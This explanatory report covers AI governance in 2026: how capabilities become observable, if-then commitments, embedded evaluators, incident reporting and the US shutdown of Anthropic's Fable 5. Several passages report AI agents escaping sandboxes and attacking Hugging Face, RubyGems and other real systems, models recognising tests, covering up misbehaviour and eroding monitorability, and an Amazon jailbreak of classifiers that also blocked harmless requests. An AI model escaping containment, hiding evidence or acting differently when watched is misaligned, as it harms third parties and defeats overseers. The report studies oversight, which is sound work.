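# How governments respond when advanced AI capabilities become known: licensing, limits on autonomy and the risk of a counter-AI arms race

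## What does it mean for advanced AI to become observable?

A few private companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence, and they usually learn what a new system can do before any government does. Since about 2023, officials, researchers and the companies have argued over what should happen when a system turns out to have a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks or coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. Proposals range from a duty to report the discovery to an international halt on development. Rival governments also watch each other's systems, and what they find may push them to reach an agreement or to build tools to disable the other side's AI.

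The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can help one person word a complaint to a landlord and another fix a payroll program. Companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a browser or a computer terminal. For example, an agent asked to buy a train ticket searches the timetable, fills in the form and pays. Autonomy is how much of this it does without a person approving each step, so an agent that asks before paying is less autonomous than one that doesn't. Such agents are fairly new. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its safety policy, it recalled that language models were little more than chat windows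 when it wrote the first version in September 2023. By 2026, they could browse the web, run code and work through many steps alone.

Developers also use models inside the company, often before releasing them to the public. This is called internal deployment. A programmer may have an unreleased model write and test her code for weeks while customers still use the older one, possibly without anyone outside the company noticing.

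An AI capability is observable when people outside the developer have good evidence that a system has it. Outside bodies can get this evidence by testing a model before or after its release. Incidents can also provide it. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and compromised the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Developers may also disclose what they have found, though the law does not always require it. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and notes that releasing an equally capable model without warning would probably have been legal. Finally, evidence can come from spies, or from employees who leak what the company meant to keep secret.

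### Existing, known and provable

A model that can break into a hospital's booking system when prompted in the right way has that capability from the end of training, even if no one has tried to use it. The developer learns of it only when a tester finds the right prompt. A regulator or a rival government may suspect the capability for months before obtaining evidence that would convince a court or an ally.

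Winter and Bullock point out that the people who create a model may at first be unaware of what it can do. A model that fails a test may pass it with different instructions, further training or better tools. A model may also pass because it memorised similar tasks, so outsiders can have credible-looking evidence of a capability it lacks. Even developers who know what their model can do may not disclose it. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports that an international expert review found that developers often keep key information proprietary and that tests before release do not always predict behaviour in use.

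Proof doesn't guarantee a response either. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) separates failures of detection from failures of action and gives an example of each. The Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student let loose by accident in 1988, was a failure of detection. It stopped about a tenth of the early internet within a day. No agency was watching for such programs, and the first computer emergency response team was created afterwards. The failure of action came after the atomic bomb was already public knowledge. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and had its own bomb by 1949.

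### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the underlying timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harms only if they foresee them while they can still change the technology. Collingridge thought this seldom happens. Early on, people can change the design but know too little about its effects to justify doing so, and by the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

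Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how cars were designed or used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Everyone can see the damage today, but change is hard because so many other technologies have grown up around the car. Parson adds in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that change is also politically hard, because by then some people's interests depend on the technology continuing.

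Parson mainly argues, though, that the record is better than the dilemma would suggest. Civil aviation and nuclear power are complicated systems whose rare, severe failures are hard to predict, yet both have good safety records (his defence of nuclear power is more contentious). He credits strong control, which made up for limited knowledge. There were relatively few facilities or highly standard designs, competent organisations ran them, engineers built in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle.

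Frontier AI fits this favorable pattern only in part. It helps that few companies train the most capable models. But Parson names artificial intelligence among the technologies so loosely defined that rules aimed at them tend to cover too much or too little, and he expects most trouble where the harm depends on how people choose to use a versatile tool. The small number of developers also stops helping once one of them publishes an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters and the developer cannot recall them.

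The speed of AI development makes this problem worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain capabilities quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. The two halves of Collingridge's problem lay decades apart for cars, but an AI developer may have trained its next model before anyone finishes studying the current one.

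### If-then commitments

One answer is to decide on the response before the evidence arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea in 2023 with the AI evaluation group METR, described it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). An if-then commitment requires certain protections to be in place if a model has a certain capability. If the protections are not ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or even developing it further. Karnofsky calls the observation that triggers this duty a "tripwire".

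His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model whose advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can do neither should not release the model or even keep it.

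Nobody can run the true experiment, which would end with the release of a weapon, so testers use easier stand-ins, such as biology questions or laboratory work with a harmless microbe. The commitment can then include a buffer, so that the duty starts when results suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

Much of the appeal of these commitments is political, because people who expect the capability next year can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive. The skeptics expect to do little more than run the tests. By September 2024 the three developers named above had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write something similar.

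The obvious weakness is that people may notice the trigger too late or disagree about whether the model has reached it. Karnofsky conceded in 2024 that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic, which he had joined that January, switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping with such weapons was low. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. The models passed most of the quick tests, but this proved little, and the slow studies took so long that stronger models were out before the studies ended. He now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that would both leave time to prevent the danger and convince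 the world of it.

That is strong evidence against if-then commitments, since it comes from the idea's own promoter, but it doesn't discredit them altogether. Anthropic did act inside the grey zone, at what it calls reasonable cost, and it credits the policy with pushing it to build better safeguards. But it could not use an ambiguous result to persuade competitors and governments. So a trigger seems to work for protections that one company can afford alone, but not for expensive ones that require everybody to act together.

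In February 2026 Anthropic drew roughly this conclusion and rewrote its policy. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the older version contained a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had abandoned earlier promises, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that a binding promise about an unfamiliar future can tie a company to the wrong action, and that the aim was never for one careful developer to slow down while the others carried on. He may be right, but a sceptic of voluntary promises would have predicted this change, and Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that voluntary promises alone would not keep risks low and that regulation would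 have to follow.

Regulation would fix the problem of broken promises, but not of triggers that come too late. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* gives an example of a commitment people might have written in 2020, "pause if AI shows deceptive or misaligned behaviour", and notes that models have now done this or nearly done it without a pause. The test is slightly unfair, since nobody agreed to those terms, but it shows how easily a threshold that once looked alarming can seem ordinary as it gets closer. People still propose such commitments. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that progress past successive capability thresholds should require proof of sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, read this as a fancy way of setting no limits.

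### Radical optionality

Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct and keeping future options open. Winter and Bullock, both of LawAI, similarly argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that governments will end up overseeing any technology with military uses like AI's, and that competent institutions take years to build. If these assumptions hold, governments that wait for clear evidence would start building those institutions too late.

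The proposed measures are mild. Companies would report to a government agency on their models and security, employees who warn officials about serious dangers would have legal protection, and governments would pay for testing and hire more experts. One reporting rule, proposed under President Biden and later dropped, would have had about five companies send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million.

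Winter and Bullock's proposal is radical because it would have governments spend almost without limit on such preparation. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the money. Croy had objected to Collingridge that flexibility is expensive, and that nobody can tell early in a technology's development how much flexibility is worth buying. The size of the stakes is a decent answer to Croy, but anyone who rejects the prediction that transformative AI is a real possibility has no reason to spend the money.

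A more common worry is abuse. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the essay, admits that agencies with these powers may start to imagine problems that call for them. The essay itself gives a harder case, the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. It argues that the government misused emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation, yet one might want officials to have the same powers in a real emergency. The essay therefore leaves wider emergency powers off its list and relies on elected bodies for oversight.

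This is prudent but incomplete. A government that followed the list would have good information and good staff, but perhaps no legal means of stopping a dangerous model. New powers could be slow to arrive, since Congress passed only 27 bills into law in 2023. The government may also fail to use the powers it already has. A reader of Bullock's article remarked that the harder problem is deciding when to use them. If-then rules are one way to decide, and Winter and Bullock mention them as a flexible kind of regulation. The two approaches depend on each other more than their separate literatures suggest, because a trigger is useless without competent people to check it, and those people need an agreed occasion to act.

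### What each response requires a government to know

Some responses require very little knowledge. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) lists items that a developer could report at an early stage, including its security measures, which teams will test the model and how many weeks they will have. An official can ask for all of these without knowing of any dangerous capability. A halt between rival states would require the most knowledge, because each government would have to convince the others of the danger and then check that they had stopped.

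| Response | What it does | What the government needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Developers report test results, security measures and incidents | Which companies train frontier models |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees can warn officials without losing their jobs | Almost nothing beforehand; enough expertise to judge a warning |
| Outside testing | Independent assessors or officials examine a model | Which models exist, including unreleased ones, and which abilities to look for |
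| Restrictions on one model | An authority delays release or demands stronger safeguards | Good evidence of a specific dangerous capability |
| Licensing | Developers need approval before training, use or release | Which models to cover, and what counts as safe enough |
| Limits on autonomy | A person must approve certain actions by AI agents | Where agents operate, and what they do without approval |
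| Pacing | Developers limit how fast capabilities grow | A trustworthy measure of capability that covers internal deployment |
| International halt | Rival states stop agreed kinds of development | Evidence of danger that rivals accept, and a way to check that they have stopped |

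## How do outsiders learn what a frontier model can do?

Outsiders can get evidence that the developer holds by testing a model before release, placing assessors inside the company, requiring incident reports, listening to employees who come forward, or tracking the computing power used in training. Some of these methods work months earlier than others. The findings may also be incomplete, because the developer can often cut them before anyone else reads them.

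### Tests before release

The most familiar method is to give outside testers access to the model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, offensive hacking and the planning of laboratory experiments. METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tests models before release.

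An outside tester sees the model but little of the company that developed it. The company decides which testers get access, how early, and on what terms they may publish.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists what such tests miss. A model that works against its developer could do damage during internal deployment, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, and a tester who has only the model can't check those. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be one of the embedded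 assessors it recommends, but its point about timing still holds.

Testing can go wrong. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after an incident in which its test agents acted against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It could not resume most of its testing until around 1 October. During the pause, the British government was learning less about hacking, one of the AI abilities that officials worry about.

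### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs a model 300 times on tasks where it might do something dangerous, and it never does. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Call the chance of a failure on each run *p*. If the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. When *p* is 1 percent, this comes to about 4.9 percent, so a model that failed one time in a hundred would get through the whole test less than one time in twenty. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. (The shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean runs.)

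But a failure rate of just under 1 percent would mean up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but this test can't establish that. A model that fails once in a thousand runs would pass the test about 74 percent of the time, then fail about a thousand times in a million uses. The tester would need about three million runs without a failure to bring the upper limit down to one in a million.

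The runs may also be less independent than they look. If the tester runs each of 30 tasks ten times, and the model does the same thing on every run of a given task, there are effectively only 30 results. The limit then rises to about 9.5 percent.

All of this assumes that test runs resemble real use, but they may not, because testers can't think of everything that millions of users will try. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, which is a deeper problem because more runs don't solve it. Three million clean runs of a test that the model recognises show only how it behaves in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

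A test in which a model does something dangerous is much more informative than one in which it doesn't. If a model breaks into a well-defended network even once in 300 attempts, that proves it is capable of doing so.

### Assessors inside the company

Developers have recently begun to give some outsiders private access to information about their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious users, and some is commercially sensitive, such as figures on computing power and training. Assessors who see it privately can at least publish their conclusions.

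METR had tried a lighter version earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the raw reasoning text the models write as they work. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed.

Anthropic signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October 2026 it went further, giving six METR staff company equipment, a workspace and nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic can require redactions to the findings METR publishes, but cannot veto them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

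In September Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access at OpenAI too. The programme that the company announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower, and each of its four assessors has a separate task:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
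- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire is studying what happens inside the models as they work, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, that gives Transluce access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each Transluce staff member who takes part. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, but the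 complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", with nearly the same tools as Anthropic's risk team | Separate limits for each assessment; Transluce says its access is not "employee-like" |
| Time | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
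| Who can cut the report | Anthropic can redact non-public information but not veto the report | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Transluce may publish nothing on internal-only models |
| What assessors can say about the cuts | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether important findings depended on them | Whether the cuts affected their conclusions |

For a government, the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious of these restrictions. The public may learn how a model behaves only after its release, even though embedded assessors can see this privately before then. Early warning was a large part of the reason for embedding them.

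Evaluators also face limits on publishing what staff tell them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo also says that OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

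NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. But he welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which will give a better indication of whether the limits were temporary early problems.

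Even limited access has let outsiders find weaknesses that no test of a finished model would have revealed. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also revealed new weaknesses.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic

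Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argues that misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. Its reasons are that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that the company's controls would probably limit the harm from milder misalignment.

METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how it had trained the models to behave. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and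 weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, under older terms that still gave Anthropic a veto. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes. So this was a fairly light review, and Anthropic let it through even though it was unflattering.

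METR agreed that the risk is low. But if that is mainly because models can't yet do enough damage, the conclusion becomes less reassuring as they improve, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would show when it no longer held.

METR used the fuller access in its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with AI systems that automate AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated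 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders who had only the public report could not have known how close the number was to two.

A developer that lets outsiders assess its work can still keep much of the evidence from the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, and METR was free to share its main conclusions and list what it couldn't discuss, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

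That makes METR's independence important. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of the people involved.

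METR's willingness to publish awkward findings is some evidence against the charge that it is soft on AI developers. But METR still lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't dismiss. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that besides access, assessors need expertise and tests that others can repeat (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

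### Incident reports

Incident reports cover what a model has actually done, so they don't depend on how closely a test resembles real life. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in immediate danger. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June. Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious ones to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs. It would also decide which models the law covers and,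 after consulting developers and other experts, set severity thresholds for incidents.

Under these schemes the government learns of an incident before the public does, and the public may never learn of it. The larger weakness is that the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long discovery can take. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of models breaking into real systems. It missed a fourth case, from January, because the search overlooked a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. A developer required to report within seven days of discovery could therefore have met the deadline with a report about seven months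 after the incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The search is reassuring evidence of the company's diligence, but an outside regulator could not repeat it.

Outsiders sometimes discover incidents themselves. Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) mention in *Suspicious Minds* that independent researchers discovered an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems months after it happened. The victim of an attack has its own logs, which the developer can't edit. Requiring victims to report attacks would therefore be a useful check on developers, though it would miss anything that stays inside the developer's network.

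### Employees who come forward

Employees can see a model in internal use and speak up before any test or report is due. If staff responsible for managing a model's risks tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, SB 53 forbids the developer to punish them. The developer can't edit such a warning, so it is the obvious remedy when a company has redacted an assessor's report or refused to attest to what its staff said.

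Whistleblowing is also the least dependable method, because outsiders can't control when an employee will come forward. Most employees know only their own team's work, may be wrong about the rest, and risk their career and perhaps a large shareholding by speaking. Whistleblower protection limited to people who manage risks may not cover an engineer who happens to notice something strange.

### Reports of computing power

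Governments can get their earliest warning from a developer's use of computing power, because a large training run needs many chips and leaves traces long before there is a finished model to test. The abandoned Biden-era reporting rule would have covered training runs above 10^26 arithmetic operations, as well as large computing clusters. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations in a run by multiplying the model's parameters by the tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the threshold.

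Such a report goes to officials, and companies have reasons to keep it from everyone else. Anthropic, for example, treats computing figures as commercially sensitive. A developer would struggle to hide a large training run completely, because chip suppliers and data-centre operators also have records. Rival states may be able to use similar evidence to check on each other.

Reported training compute measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do. DeepSeek's cheap training run shows how capable a model can be with relatively little computing. Compute reports are best used to decide which models to examine, and even then a fixed threshold will miss more of the models that need examining as training becomes more efficient.

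### Can people oversee what they cannot evaluate?

All these methods assume that somebody can make sense of the evidence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this assumption fails as AI systems become more capable than the people who oversee them. He compares six arrangements, starting with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It predicts about as well as untrained volunteers. Outsiders can't check its reasoning because the method is a trade secret, but a court could solve that problem by ordering the company to disclose the method.

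Rost thinks disclosure stops working with frontier models. An overseer can hold a system to account only by judging its conduct. If the system can tell when someone is watching and adjust what it does, its conduct under observation is a poor guide to its conduct at other times, and even full access to its weights and training logs doesn't solve this. The system may also help oversee itself. Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of Claude, and Claude did much of the searching for Claude's own break-ins.

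One could reply that people already oversee experts whose work they couldn't do. Few members of Congress could judge software that reads medical scans, yet by early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Legislators and patients rely on specialist reviewers, public advisory committees, a database of injuries and malfunctions, and the agency's power to order recalls. Rost himself rates accountability there as strong.

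This reply works for the devices the FDA reviews, because its reviewers can still understand them and most do one narrow job. The agency had authorised no device based on generative AI. If no human specialist can follow what a frontier model is doing, the second expert may have to be another AI system, and people would then need a reason to trust that one.

Outsiders also need working tools and unaltered records. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had expected. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said that developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as any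 other critical security system.

Rost's evidence doesn't show that oversight must fail. He rated all six cases himself, and he concedes that the arrangements for the most capable systems are also among the weakest in design. Voluntary promises might therefore work badly because they are voluntary rather than because the systems are more capable. He also finds that the power to correct or halt a system holds up better than the ability to justify decisions about it. An official can order a shutdown without understanding the model but needs a reason to do so, and for now that reason would probably come from records and assessors that the developer controls.

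## What did governments do when dangerous capabilities were shown in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government issued an order that took two frontier models offline worldwide. It acted on information from Amazon rather than from the developer's records or assessors. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that made it voluntary for companies to show their models to the government. Officials improvised like this for much of the year because few existing laws fitted what they were learning about the models.

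### Claude Mythos and the voluntary order

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and, with little human help, write attacks that exploit them. Anthropic did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar capabilities. Anthropic disclosed the capability itself, so the government didn't have to discover it.

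The first visible response came after about a month. In early May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation to beat China. The administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day in office. An analysis on Mondaq attributes the shift to two models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

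A broader measure, an executive order, nearly failed. Trump was going to sign it on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft proposed a 90-day review period for each model. The version he signed privately on 2 June cut this to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

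The order covers hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified benchmarks, and the government then has a period to review a model before release (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). A model that could endanger critical infrastructure becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer and the government then choose "trusted partners", who receive the model before everyone else so that they can strengthen their defences (California Insider, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*).

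A developer can decline all of this. The order states that it gives no authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, criticised the order for still allowing companies to release powerful systems, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggested that the order could become a foundation for stronger federal oversight.

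Two months after Mythos, the United States had a plan for examining such models but no working procedure. Officials would need until August to write the details, and Anthropic released its next model a week after the signing.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 used the same underlying model, so its safety depended heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, hoping that a user who got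 slightly past them would still be well short of anything harmful.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

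The government published neither the order nor its reasons. But a senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic had been reckless in responding to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials therefore seem to have objected to both the jailbreak and how Anthropic handled the report.

There is a decent case for what officials did. On 12 June, they may not have known how much of the underlying model's capability the Amazon technique could unlock. If it unlocked all of it, anyone with an account could have had some of the best hacking help in the world. A careful investigation would have taken weeks, and the model would have been available throughout.

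Anthropic's investigation found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it asked to write the demonstration attack could do so, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

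If this is right, the order protected very little, because a foreign attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and its comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. But Anthropic says that CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the department, because the earlier safeguards were in place when it issued its order.

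The shutdown also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to defend their networks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *When the Government Calls a Security Tool a Threat* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity professionals said this made the country less safe.

#### The legal power behind the order

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* has to rely on press reports to identify the directive's legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The act lets the department "inform" a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

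Those letters usually concern particular buyers. The June letter covered every foreign national and a product that had no previous export restrictions, and Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented. The government also did not explain how a power concerning weapons of mass destruction applies to a model that finds software flaws, which is not obvious.

Commerce's silence encouraged speculation, reported by Just Security, that the government was singling Anthropic out again. In February, the Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk during the contract dispute that Winter and Bullock discuss. Just Security says Commerce could end the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other companies' models might face similar restrictions. It adds that without broader safety rules, Commerce may be able to act only through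 private, one-off orders.

#### What Anthropic agreed to

The government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company about "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

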